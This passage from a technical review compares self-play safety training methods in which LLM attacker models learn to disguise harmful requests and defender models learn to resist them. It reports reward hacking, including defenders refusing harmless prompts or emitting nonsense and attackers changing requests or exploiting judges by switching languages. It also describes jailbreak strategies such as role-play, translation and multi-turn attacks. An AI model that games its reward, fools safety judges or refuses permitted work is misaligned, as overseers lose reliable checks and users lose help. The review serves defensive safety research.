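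SFT had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B "abliterated", a version of Llama with its tendency to refuse removed. It also made self-play safer for this model, cutting ASR from 53.6% to 24.0%. The game also clearly harmed this model's conversation. After self-play alone, its average AlpacaEval answer shrank to a quarter of its original length, and SFT restored most of the lost length.

Hidden reasoning matters a great deal for Llama. Without it, the official Llama model had an attack success rate of only 2.4%, but it answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts. The abliterated model answered 47.0%. Both models refuse almost anything that looks suspicious, and hidden reasoning seems to help them tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

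The case for hidden reasoning is much weaker on Qwen. Without hidden reasoning or any SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 95.2% of harmless prompts and kept most of its chat score. It also had a lower ASR than the full method (37.3% against 48.9%). The 14-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with an ASR of 30.8% without hidden reasoning and 37.2% for the full method. So on Qwen, SFT may partly be repairing damage caused by the reasoning format. Hidden reasoning did make the attacks more varied on the abliterated Llama, but these safety and chat scores give developers using Qwen good reason to try leaving it out.

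### Where quality suffers

Liu and colleagues describe the loss in general ability as small, which is true of knowledge tests such as MMLU, where scores barely moved. It is less true of IFEval, which checks whether a model follows verifiable instructions such as length limits. The official Llama model's IFEval score fell from 77.3% to 54.7% after self-play, and SFT raised it only to 69.3%. Its chat score didn't fully recover either, and it lost about three points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After the full method, the abliterated Llama answered 80.6% of the adversarial harmless prompts, down from 99.2%.

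Qwen's chat scores recovered completely with SFT, but its IFEval scores did not. The 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Static training with SFT gave almost the same result (74.6%), so self-play probably did not cause the drop. Without hidden reasoning, the score was 79.9%.

Sharing weights also made the attacker sometimes refuse to attack, a problem largely confined to Llama. Liu and colleagues sampled several thousand rewriting tasks from steps 100 to 200. The official Llama refused 25.3% of them, while none of the Qwen models refused more than 0.11%. One Llama attacker refused a harmless question about Cambodian history. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to over-refuse. But the abliterated version, which had almost no tendency to refuse before training, also refused 7.2% of the time, so some of its caution probably came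 from its practice as a defender. Liu and colleagues see the refusals as a safety feature because they make the attacker role harder to misuse. However, each refusal also wastes an attack during training.

### How far the advantage extends

Most of self-play's advantage appears on WildJailbreak, the dataset that also supplied the training seeds. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench attacks and a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask a model to play a character without rules. For the official Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, self-play with SFT was no better than static training with SFT on either test. On HarmBench, Qwen's ASR was 16.1% with self-play and 15.9% with static training. The abliterated Llama did better with self-play on both tests, by about four points on HarmBench and six on the role-play prompts.

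Variation between runs makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. Across eight checkpoints of the abliterated Llama trained with the full method, the WildJailbreak ASR averaged 24.0% ± 8.1 points. If the official Llama varies as much, its 4.5-point advantage over static training with SFT could be due to chance. The 19-point advantage on the abliterated model is much harder to attribute to chance.

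Self-RedTeam transfers easily between model families. Liu and colleagues switched from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, batch size, KL penalty or SFT weight. They contrast this with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Circuit breakers cut the WildJailbreak ASR from 67.5% to 31.2% on Llama but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their co-training method gives Qwen2.5-7B a lower ASR than Self-RedTeam does, with fewer refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

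### Learning curves

Liu and colleagues plotted each role's progress over training, averaged over eight runs. In self-play, the defender loses at first while the attacker improves. The attacker's success then declines as the defender learns to give harmless replies and to refuse the right prompts. By the end, nearly 100% of the defender's replies to its own attacker are harmless.

The statically trained defender does better than the self-play defender early on and judges when to refuse more accurately during training, but it does worse on WildJailbreak. Once it handles its fixed prompts, almost every reply earns the same reward, so it learns little from the remaining steps. The self-play defender encounters new failures for longer.

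An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender shows the opposite problem. Its success rate stays high throughout, but by the end only about half its rewrites keep the seed's intent. It has learned to win by changing the request, which can be easier than disguising it. The self-play attacker gets the same reward for keeping the intent, so this shortcut seems to work because the opponent is fixed.

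The self-play curve can also mislead, because it measures performance against only one opponent, which shares the defender's weights and probably many of its blind spots. A defender that almost never fails against its own attacker can still be vulnerable to other prompts. After the full method, the abliterated Llama still responded harmfully to 24.0% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts.

The static defender may also generalise worse simply because its training data contained no disguised requests, which WildJailbreak's adversarial set tests. Liu and colleagues describe that data as attacks collected in advance, but the 26,000 prompts in their dataset are plain requests, and they count the attacker's rewrites as an addition to the static data. If the static defender was trained only on plain requests, some of self-play's advantage would come from having any disguised prompts in the training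 data, whether or not the attacker kept adapting. A fairer control would train a fresh defender on a fixed set of attacks saved from a finished self-play run.

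## Separate models for attack and defence

When one model is trained as both attacker and defender, training in one role may harm its performance in the other. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) argues this from gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. It concludes that a model using the same weights for both roles drifts towards consistency with itself, so its attacks put little pressure on its defence. The argument supports only a weaker conclusion, but it has prompted a low-compute alternative to using either one shared model or two full ones.

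### The gradient argument

Let $r$ be the defender's reward for one exchange, positive if it resists the attack and negative if it gives a harmful answer. The attacker's reward is $-r$. If $y_A$ is the attack and $y_D$ the response, reinforcement learning on the two roles pushes the weights in the directions

$$g_D=\mathbb E\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\big],\qquad g_A=-\mathbb E\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big].$$

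When both roles use the same weights $\theta$, the update is the sum:

$$g_D+g_A=\mathbb E\Big[r\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big].$$

After a resisted attack, $r$ is positive, so the update makes the safe response more probable and the attack less probable. La Malfa and colleagues infer that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle, instead of looking for stronger ones. After a successful attack, both signs flip, so the update makes the attack more probable and the harmful response that made it succeed less probable. In their account, these two updates conflict in the shared weights, and the model settles in a middle ground where it does neither job well.

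The signs alone can't show this, because a separate attacker also drops attacks that fail and repeats attacks that work. What sharing adds is a side effect of each role's update on the other role. Suppose the developer takes one small step of size $\eta$ in the direction $g_D$, to improve only the defender. To first order, the attacker's expected reward changes by

$$-\eta\,\lVert g_D\rVert^2+\eta\,\langle g_A,g_D\rangle .$$

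The first term is the harm to the attacker from facing a better defender, which a separate attacker would also suffer. The second term exists only because the weights are shared. La Malfa and colleagues write the whole change as a single inner product, which doesn't separate the two terms.

If $\langle g_A,g_D\rangle$ is negative, training on defence makes the model a worse attacker. If it is positive, training on defence makes the model a better attacker, which is plausible because both roles need to recognise what makes a prompt dangerous. The argument therefore proves that the roles can interfere, but it doesn't give the sign or size of the interference, and it covers only one small training step. The notation also omits the instructions that tell the model which role to play. A model can behave very differently under different instructions, so the two gradients may not interfere much.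 Computing both gradients on saved checkpoints would settle the sign, but the paper's experiments compare only finished models.

Self-RedTeam's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that shared weights settle into a stagnant compromise. Its defenders beat statically trained ones on disguised requests, and its attacks stayed varied while those of an attacker trained alone grew more alike. Liu and colleagues found it very important to rescale each role's advantages separately, but this only corrects an imbalance in how strongly each role pushes. It doesn't remove the inner product of the two roles' gradients, which also depends on their directions. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* even presents the opposing pressures on shared weights as an advantage, because they force the model to be both inventive and robust.

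One symptom, the Llama attacker's tendency to refuse to attack, does fit the objection. But Self-RedTeam's Qwen attackers hardly ever refused, and La Malfa and colleagues ran all their experiments on Qwen.

### One frozen model with two adapters

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the base model and trains a small add-on for each role. The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

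$$W+\tfrac{\alpha}{k}BA,$$

where $W$ stays fixed, $B$ and $A$ are thin trainable matrices, $k$ is the rank (the width they share) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 128,000. Attack updates change only the attacker's adapter and defence updates change only the defender's, so the interference term vanishes. Each role then affects the other only through the text it writes.

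La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's code and kept its seed prompts, role instructions and WildGuard judge. They trained adapters of rank 16 or 32 for 100 to 200 steps on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest adapters added 250 million parameters, about 2% of the model, and took five hours to train on three H200 GPUs.

ABS's advantage over Self-RedTeam shrinks as the model grows. At 3 billion parameters, ABS did better on all seven measures of resistance to harmful prompts. For example, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests was 72.1% for ABS, 88.5% for Self-RedTeam and 94.9% for the original model. At 7 billion, each method did better on three measures and they tied on one. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on five of the seven, and ABS answered direct harmful requests from one test set slightly more often than the original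 model did.

ABS preserved general ability better than Self-RedTeam, at least in the smaller models. At 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on five reasoning and maths tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam and to 73.8% with ABS. At 14 billion, the ABS scores match the original model's on all five tests to three decimal places, so the adapter seems to have hardly changed those skills.

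### Cross-play between the two methods

La Malfa and colleagues compared the attackers by having each one rewrite 100 harmful requests. The targets were the original Qwen models and, in cross-play, the other method's defender of the same size. GPT-5.4 judged whether the target had given substantive harmful help. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker | Original Qwen, 3B | Original Qwen, 7B | Other method's defender, 3B | Other method's defender, 7B |
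|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| ABS | 35 | 24 | 17 | 18 |

The gaps of 11 and 12 points in cross-play are probably real, but with 100 prompts per cell they are uncertain by several points either way. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Self-RedTeam's defenders are markedly more permissive than their own. Cross-play alone can't show this, because it changes both the attacker and the defender. At 7 billion parameters, the ABS attacker did 2.7 times as well as Self-RedTeam's against the same original Qwen and 3 times as well in cross-play, so almost all of the cross-play gap comes from the stronger attacker. At 3 billion, the ratio rises from 1.9 against the original Qwen to 2.8 in cross-play, so a difference between the defenders could explain more of the gap.

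The stronger attacks may have a cause other than the removal of gradient conflict. At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's attacker often failed at the basic task and wrote comments about improving a prompt instead of a prompt, according to a comparison by GPT-5.4. A frozen base model may have been better at following its instructions. ABS attacks were also much longer at 3 billion parameters (233 tokens on average, against 59 for Self-RedTeam) and at 7 billion (251 against 90), but at 14 billion the lengths were close (136 and 122).

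ABS separates the roles and also restricts training to a small adapter. La Malfa and colleagues don't report a run with one adapter serving both roles, which would have been the natural control for the effect of separation. They also tried several adapter ranks and stopping points on the same tests used for their main results, so the chosen versions probably look a little better than they would on fresh tests.

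Training with adapters was also unstable. The 7-billion-parameter model with rank-32 adapters seemed stable after 50 steps, with an ASR of 80.2% on WildJailbreak. After 100 steps the ASR was 100%, and the model properly answered only 3.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. In collapsed runs, the model typically output strings of exclamation marks. La Malfa and colleagues say that larger models need careful tuning to avoid this.

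### MAGIC: a trained attacker and alternating phases

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also object that shared weights create conflicting gradients, but they use two full models. They train the attacker before the two models compete, because an ordinary Llama model refuses most requests to rewrite harmful prompts.

Before the attacker trains against the defender, Wen and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to teach it how to disguise prompts. SorryBench provides 8,800 pairs of plain and disguised prompts, made by applying 20 rewriting strategies, such as role-play, persuasion and translation, to 440 harmful requests. The pairs don't include the reasoning that leads from one prompt to the other, so Wen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write it in the first person. They also added 20,000 harmless prompts with suspicious-looking rewrites from another model.

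The two models then take turns, with 15 GRPO updates each and the defender going first:

1. In a defender phase, the attacker is frozen and writes one attack per seed prompt. The defender writes four responses to it, and GRPO compares the four.
2. In an attacker phase, the defender is frozen. The attacker writes four attacks on each seed, the defender answers each once, and GRPO compares the attacks.

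The seeds are 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplies the rewards. These are zero-sum, except that the attacker gets a small reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its prompt. The phases are short enough that neither model trains for long against an outdated opponent. The design also suits the equilibrium Wen and colleagues aim for, in which the defender gives its best response to every attack.

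On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, MAGIC cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 19.8%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 44.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, MAGIC cut the rate from 58.3% to 7.6%, and Self-RedTeam cut it to 40.2%. The comparison favours MAGIC because Qwen3Guard was the judge in both its training and the test, while Self-RedTeam had trained against WildGuard. When GPT-4o judged the 7-billion-parameter defenders against five automated attack methods not used in training, MAGIC still did better than Self-RedTeam, but by 4 to 12 points. Multi-turn attacks succeeded against MAGIC far more often. With ten strategies per request, they succeeded on 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model.

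MAGIC's component tests gave surprising results about what the learning attacker contributes. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. "Answered" is the share of harmless prompts the model answered, and "Chat" is its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | Answered, WildJailbreak | Answered, XSTest | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
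| Defender alone, plain prompts | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen pre-trained attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Attacker without pre-training | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Full MAGIC has the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions, but it answers nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model and chats about as well. So the pre-trained, adapting attacker mainly taught the defender when not to refuse, and the defender lost some resistance to attacks. When Wen and colleagues gave the defender hidden reasoning, its XSTest answer rate fell to 70%. That agrees with Self-RedTeam's Qwen results, where hidden reasoning seemed to do more harm than good.

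The balance was worse at 14 billion parameters, where MAGIC's chat score fell from 38.1% to 31.0% and the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

The trained attacker was stronger than an ordinary Qwen model against all four targets that had not gone through MAGIC's training. With one attempt at each of 600 requests, its ASR against the original Qwen2.5-7B was 58.0%, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 31.3%, compared with 24.7%. The trained attacker had no advantage against MAGIC's own defender, where its ASR was 9.0% and the ordinary attacker's was 10.5%. This suggests that the defender had learned the trained attacker's methods in particular.

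When Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages against each other, the attacker improved early, but its progress then slowed. They interpret this as the game settling into equilibrium. It could also mean that the attacker had reached the limit of its ability, and they acknowledge that its search depends heavily on its pre-training and size.

### CHASE: no attack examples at all

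*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to preparing the attacker. It gives a 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 model no example attacks, only an instruction to rewrite a request without changing its intent. The model learns to disguise requests through GRPO, with eight attempts at each one. Its reward multiplies a score for getting a detailed, convincing answer by a score for keeping the original intent, so failing at either brings the reward close to zero.

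The defender is Llama-3.1-8B, and both models train through LoRA adapters. After the attacker's phase, the defender trains with GRPO on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 rewrites that had fooled it. As described earlier, GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same request, but the defender usually refuses a plain request every time and complies with a rewrite every time. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on the successful rewrites from 0% to 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many responses from this partly trained defender and used the best refusals, along with ordinary helpful answers, for supervised fine-tuning. Where the defender never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

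They tested the defender on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on. They used the StrongREJECT score, which is zero for a refusal and rises with how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The mean score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one cycle, 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three, a total reduction of 76%. PAIR, a method that rewrites its attack after each refusal, remained the hardest to resist. On one of the two datasets, attacks translated into languages such as Zulu became slightly more effective after training.

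A control experiment suggests that the source of the attacks matters. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the first cycle with attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker's rewrites. The resulting defender cut PAIR's scores by 87% and 72% on the two datasets but barely improved against the persuasion attacks. Its mean reduction was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for CHASE. This shows the danger of training on one family of attacks, but not that an attacker must start without examples, because a mixture of several families might have worked as well.

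Training made the defender refuse many harmless prompts. After the first cycle it refused none of 100 everyday prompts, but it answered only 44.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Wen and colleagues measured 90.8% for the same starting model. It did worst on questions about games and fiction, answering 8% of them. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals as a consequence of resisting attacks disguised as fiction. They report these results only for the first cycle, so the side effects that accompanied the 76% reduction are unknown.

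### AdvGame: comparisons instead of scores

Paulus and colleagues train two full models at the same time in a scheme they call AdvGame. They keep the models separate partly because of the risk of gradients leaking between roles, and partly because a model that will write harmful attacks when given the right prompt is unsafe to release, however well it defends itself. With separate weights, the developer can release the defender and withhold the attacker.

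For each seed, the attacker writes two rewrites and the defender writes two responses to each. A judge compares the responses to the same rewrite, which gives the defender two DPO pairs. The judge then compares the two rewrites, using the better response to each, which gives the attacker one pair. A rewrite that abandons the seed's intent can't win against one that keeps it.

The attacker's goal is not the exact opposite of the defender's. The attacker wins by getting the defender to comply on a harmful seed or deflect on a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues chose these goals because in a strictly zero-sum game the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good deflection. The collapsed ABS run shows that this risk is real, since the test judge seems to have counted the run's nonsense output as harmful.

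AdvGame handles instability by averaging. The exchanges come from slow-moving copies of the two models, which follow

$$\bar\pi_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t+\gamma\,\pi_\theta ,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\bar\pi_t$ is its copy and $\gamma$ is a small number. Each player therefore faces a smoothed version of its opponent. DPO tolerates training on text from a slightly different model, whereas GRPO is designed for text from the current one. Paulus and colleagues report that this made training much more stable. They also report better safety on Qwen2.5-7B than Self-RedTeam achieved, no loss of usefulness, and an attacker that works against models it never trained with. AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, its judge and its learning algorithm, so separate weights can't take sole credit.

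### Memory, stability and the attacker

The five designs make different trade-offs.

| Design | Models for the two roles | Updates | Attacker's starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One shared model | Both roles every step | The model it defends |
| ABS | One frozen model, two adapters | Both roles every step | The model it defends |
| MAGIC | Two full models | 15 steps each in turn | Pre-trained on 20 strategies |
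| CHASE | A 14B and an 8B model with adapters | One long phase each | A larger model, no attack examples |
| AdvGame | Two full models and an averaged copy of each | Both models every step | Qwen, or a Llama with refusals removed |

ABS separates the roles with the least memory. At 16 bits per weight, a second 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB just to store, while a rank-16 adapter takes about 0.16 GB. MAGIC used eight GPUs, four for each role. CHASE ran on a single 48 GB GPU by combining adapters, 4-bit weights and separate phases. AdvGame needs the most memory of the five, and its averaged copies help keep it stable.

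It is harder to say which design produces the strongest attacker, because the papers use different requests, judges and targets. Even the same method gets different results in different papers. Self-RedTeam's ASR for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak is 48.9% in its original paper, 44.2% in MAGIC's tests and 72.6% in those of La Malfa and colleagues. The clearest advantage of separate models is that the developer can choose the attacker freely. It can be a larger model than the defender, as in CHASE, or a model that already writes attacks before training, as in AdvGame's Llama runs. ABS limits this choice because both its adapters use the same base model, and an attacker built on a cautious model may still refuse to write attacks.

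## Rewards and the ways players exploit them

In all of these designs, the models train on a judge's scores or preferences, and each learns whatever raises its score. If refusing everything scores well, the defender drifts towards refusing everything, even if the developer didn't intend that. Researchers call this reward hacking. Giving the two roles separate weights doesn't prevent it, because both still learn from the judge. Self-RedTeam's reward is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so reveals most of the known failures.

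### What Self-RedTeam pays for

Liu and colleagues turn the labels from their judge, WildGuard, into four reward terms:

- **Harm.** The defender gains $r_{\text{harm}}$ for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one.
- **Refusal.** The defender gains $r_{\text{ref}}$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite.
- **Format.** Each role gains or loses $r_{\text{fmt}}$ depending on whether the software can separate its reasoning from its answer.
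- **Faithfulness.** The attacker gains $r_{\text{rev}}$ if its prompt gets the same label as the seed, harmful or harmless, and loses it otherwise.

The attacker's harm and refusal terms are the defender's with the sign reversed. The other two terms lie outside the zero-sum game.

The paper gives the four sizes only as symbols, so the arithmetic below uses 1 for each. It leaves out the format term, which any well-formatted output earns. Liu and colleagues don't do these sums, but the results follow directly from the rules.

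| Judge's label for the prompt | Defender's reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose half the prompts are harmful. An ideal defender refuses those and answers the rest, for an average of 2. A defender that refuses everything averages 1, and one that complies with everything averages 0. With harmful prompts only, refusing everything also earns 2, so the reward can't tell it from ideal behaviour. More generally, if a share $h$ of the prompts is harmful, the ideal defender beats the one that always refuses by

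$$2(1-h)\,r_{\text{ref}}.$$

The harm weight doesn't affect the reward for blanket refusal, because a refusal is never harmful. With this reward, a developer can penalize blanket refusal more heavily only by adding harmless prompts or raising the refusal weight.

As the second row of the table shows, a defender that answers a request for help with a scam by explaining how to recognise scams earns 2 if WildGuard counts the reply as a refusal and 0 if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues introduced the refusal term to encourage more careful replies than blanket refusals. The term does this for harmless prompts, but for harmful ones it rewards a blanket refusal at least as much as a thoughtful alternative.

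The last row is worse because the two terms cancel. A harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless earns 0, the same as refusing, while a harmless answer earns more than either. The best-disguised attacks fall into this row, since a disguise good enough to fool the defender may also fool WildGuard.

The attacker's reward in the same case is just as odd. If the attacker disguises a harmful seed so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless, and the defender then gives a harmful answer, the attacker gets 0 from the game and −1 for faithfulness. Its total of −1 is the same as for a clumsy attack that WildGuard recognises and the defender refuses, while a recognisable attack that succeeds totals 3. The reward therefore steers the attacker away from harmful prompts that WildGuard can't recognise. This matches Liu and colleagues' instructions to the attacker, which require the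 rewritten prompt to remain detectably harmful.

The exact cancellation depends on equal weights. If the refusal weight were larger than the harm weight, a harmful answer in the last row would get a higher reward than a refusal, so the harm weight should be larger. Another fix would be to drop the refusal term whenever the reply is harmful, which would give a harmful answer −1 and a refusal 0.

### Refusing everything

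The most familiar exploit is blanket refusal, where the defender refuses every prompt. This is an equilibrium in a game with only harmful prompts. The standard remedy is to include harmless seeds, but that isn't always enough. Half of Self-RedTeam's seeds were harmless, yet without hidden reasoning its Llama models still refused about half of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in WildJailbreak. Testing only on XSTest would have missed this, because the official Llama answered 98.5% of the harmless prompts there and the abliterated version answered 92.4%.

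Bullwinkel and colleagues use a different reward in AdvGRPO, a co-training method published in June 2026. On harmful requests, the defender earns $1-\mathcal A$, where $\mathcal A$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how fully its reply satisfies the attacker's aim. On harmless requests, it earns a helpfulness score $\mathcal H$, also between 0 and 1. If half the requests are harmful, a perfect defender averages 1, while a defender that always refuses or always complies averages about 0.5.

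GRPO produces no update from a group of replies with equal rewards, so a defender that already refuses everything scores badly on harmless prompts without learning from them. Self-RedTeam rescales rewards over the whole batch, so a defender that refused everything would get an advantage of +1 for refusing harmful prompts and −1 for refusing harmless ones, and the negative advantage would push it back towards answering. With GRPO, a developer has to catch the problem while some of the defender's replies to harmless prompts still contain an answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues track helpfulness on harmless prompts throughout co-training to check that it stays high.

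### Changing the request

The attacker can cheat by writing a different request from the one it was given. When Self-RedTeam's attacker trained alone, only about half of its rewrites kept the seed's intent. The reward rules may explain this. Suppose the seed is harmless and the fixed defender complies with almost anything, as the abliterated Llama does. A faithful rewrite gets a harmless answer, so the attacker loses 2 points in the game and gains 1 for faithfulness, for a total of −1. If the attacker ignores the seed and asks for something harmful, it gains 2 points in the game and loses 1 for unfaithfulness, for a total of +1.

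Against a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, the faithful rewrite still totals −1 but the harmful substitute now totals −3, so the faithful rewrite scores higher. A defender that learns to refuse therefore discourages unfaithful rewrites better than the faithfulness term does alone. To remove the incentive to substitute a harmful prompt when the defender is fully compliant, $r_{\text{rev}}$ would have to exceed $r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{ref}}$.

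This would also explain the figure of about half, because an attacker that wrote a harmful prompt for every seed would match the label only on the harmful half. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that the attacker trained alone kept producing prompts about disinformation campaigns from seeds on unrelated subjects.

Another weakness of the faithfulness term is that it compares only two labels, so an attacker could replace a difficult harmful request with an easier one and still earn the full reward. It isn't clear that self-play would prevent this. The attacker is instructed to stay on topic, but no reward term enforces the instruction. AdvGRPO does better because its judge scores each attack prompt for faithfulness to the particular request, as well as for coherence and use of the assigned strategy.

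Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that in multi-turn training, the attacker often answers the harmful request itself instead of asking the defender. This can earn reward if the defender then continues or repeats the material, because the judge scores the defender's text. They use a fixed rule that sets the prompt score to zero when the attacker's message contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks, headings or numbered lists. The rule needs little compute and is hard to dispute, but an attacker could evade it by answering in ordinary paragraphs.

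### Useless text

Self-RedTeam's harm and refusal terms don't measure the quality of a response. If WildGuard labels nonsense as harmless and not a refusal, a defender that replies to everything with nonsense would average 1 on these terms, the same as one that refuses everything. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones with nonsense would earn the full 2.

Training doesn't usually go that far. The penalty for drifting from the starting model helps prevent it, and judges don't always treat nonsense as harmless, as the collapsed adapter run suggests. A milder version, the loss of chat quality described earlier, is common. On Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden-reasoning format seems to cause most of the loss. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 21.1% to 14.3% after self-play with hidden reasoning, but only to 19.1% without it. The reward still played a part, because it gave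 the model no incentive to recover the lost quality.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is an SFT term, which brought this model's score back to 21.2%. AdvGRPO instead puts quality into the reward. Its helpfulness score depends on whether the answer addresses the request and how much detail it gives, so terse answers score lower. This could encourage padding, since a judge can mistake length for detail.

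### Fooling the judge

An attacker and a defender can both improve their scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and long training gives them many chances to find those mistakes. AdvGRPO's defender, for example, earns close to 1 on a harmful request whenever the judge gives the reply a low harm score, so a reply in a language the judge handles poorly could pass as safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the reward to zero if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin. This blocks a switch to Chinese or Arabic but not to Indonesian or Swahili, which use Latin letters.

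Self-RedTeam's refusal term gives some protection against this kind of trick. When WildGuard labels a prompt harmful but mistakes the defender's harmful answer for a harmless one, the defender still loses the refusal term and scores 0, whereas refusing would have scored 2. The defender gets the full reward for the trick only on prompts that WildGuard also mislabels as harmless.

How much judge exploitation happened in Self-RedTeam's actual runs is hard to establish. Much of the evaluation uses the WildGuard project's own test suite, and a defender that has learned that project's idea of harm could do well there for the wrong reasons. Better evidence comes from attacks and judges that played no part in training:

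1. HarmBench has its own classifier and its attacks come from other methods. After self-play with SFT, the ASR fell by more than 11 points on both Qwen2.5-7B and the official Llama, so the defenders learned something beyond pleasing WildGuard, even though static training did equally well.
2. Liu and colleagues also ran X-Teaming, an automated attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, on 50 harmful requests with ten attack plans each. The ASR fell from 76% to 42% on Llama, from 88% to 62% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 76% to 66% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of four requests.
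3. On StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 92.0% to 97.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.1% to 91.2% on the abliterated Llama. On the official Llama it fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8%.

The StrongREJECT drop is small and starts near the maximum score, so it isn't evidence of serious exploitation, but it does mean that scores did not improve on every independent test. The X-Teaming results are the most persuasive of the three, at least on Llama and the smallest Qwen, because a defender that had only learned to exploit WildGuard's quirks on single prompts would be unlikely to improve against a multi-turn attack. These tests don't replace human raters, who found a much smaller improvement in MART than its reward model's scores indicated.

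### More signals for each attempt

A sparse reward, one that is almost always zero, teaches a player little, including how to exploit it. MART's attacker had this problem once most of its attacks failed. A dense reward gives credit for partial progress, so failed attempts can receive different scores.

AdvGRPO makes the reward dense in several ways. GPT-4.1 scores each output from 0 to 1 using a rubric that multiplies its criteria. An attack that gets detailed but irrelevant text therefore scores zero, whereas averaging the criteria might give it a middling score. The attacker also earns the separate prompt score described above, which varies even when every attack fails. Attackers that reason before writing earn a third score for their reasoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues added it because such attackers often recognised the task as adversarial and held back, or reasoned at length without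 focus. The reasoning score is zero if the reasoning shows the attacker holding back.

In conversations, AdvGRPO rewards each turn separately and ends the exchange early once the attack score passes 0.9. Per-turn rewards make it clear which message worked, but they undervalue an innocent opening question that prepares a later one, because the defender's reply to it doesn't satisfy the harmful aim. AdvGRPO partly compensates through its prompt score, which judges the attacker's messages as a series and considers how they escalate. MTSA instead scores how the whole conversation ends.

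When several scores are added together, the score with the widest spread almost entirely determines how the totals compare. AdvGRPO therefore uses a method called GDPO to rescale each score within the group before adding them, and then rescales the total over the batch. The invented example below has four attempts at one request, with the scores weighted equally.

| Attempt | Attack score | Prompt score | Advantage if added first | Advantage if rescaled first |
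|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.41 |

When the scores are added first, prompt quality hardly matters. When they are rescaled first, a failed attack with a slightly better prompt counts as much as a successful attack with a slightly worse one. This gives the prompt score too much weight here, and doubling the weight on the attack score would move the two middle advantages to −0.45 and 0.45. Rescaling is also risky because a difference of 0.1 in a language model's score for a prompt may be noise, but rescaling makes it count as much as the difference between success and failure. Dense rewards help the attacker learn faster, but they also give it more judgements to exploit.

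Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers in stages, first on single prompts, then on conversations, and finally against a learning defender. In the first two stages, GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge, so a harmful reply that GPT-4.1 doesn't classify as harmful could go unrewarded. In testing, they guarded against this by using the HarmBench classifier and targets from other developers.

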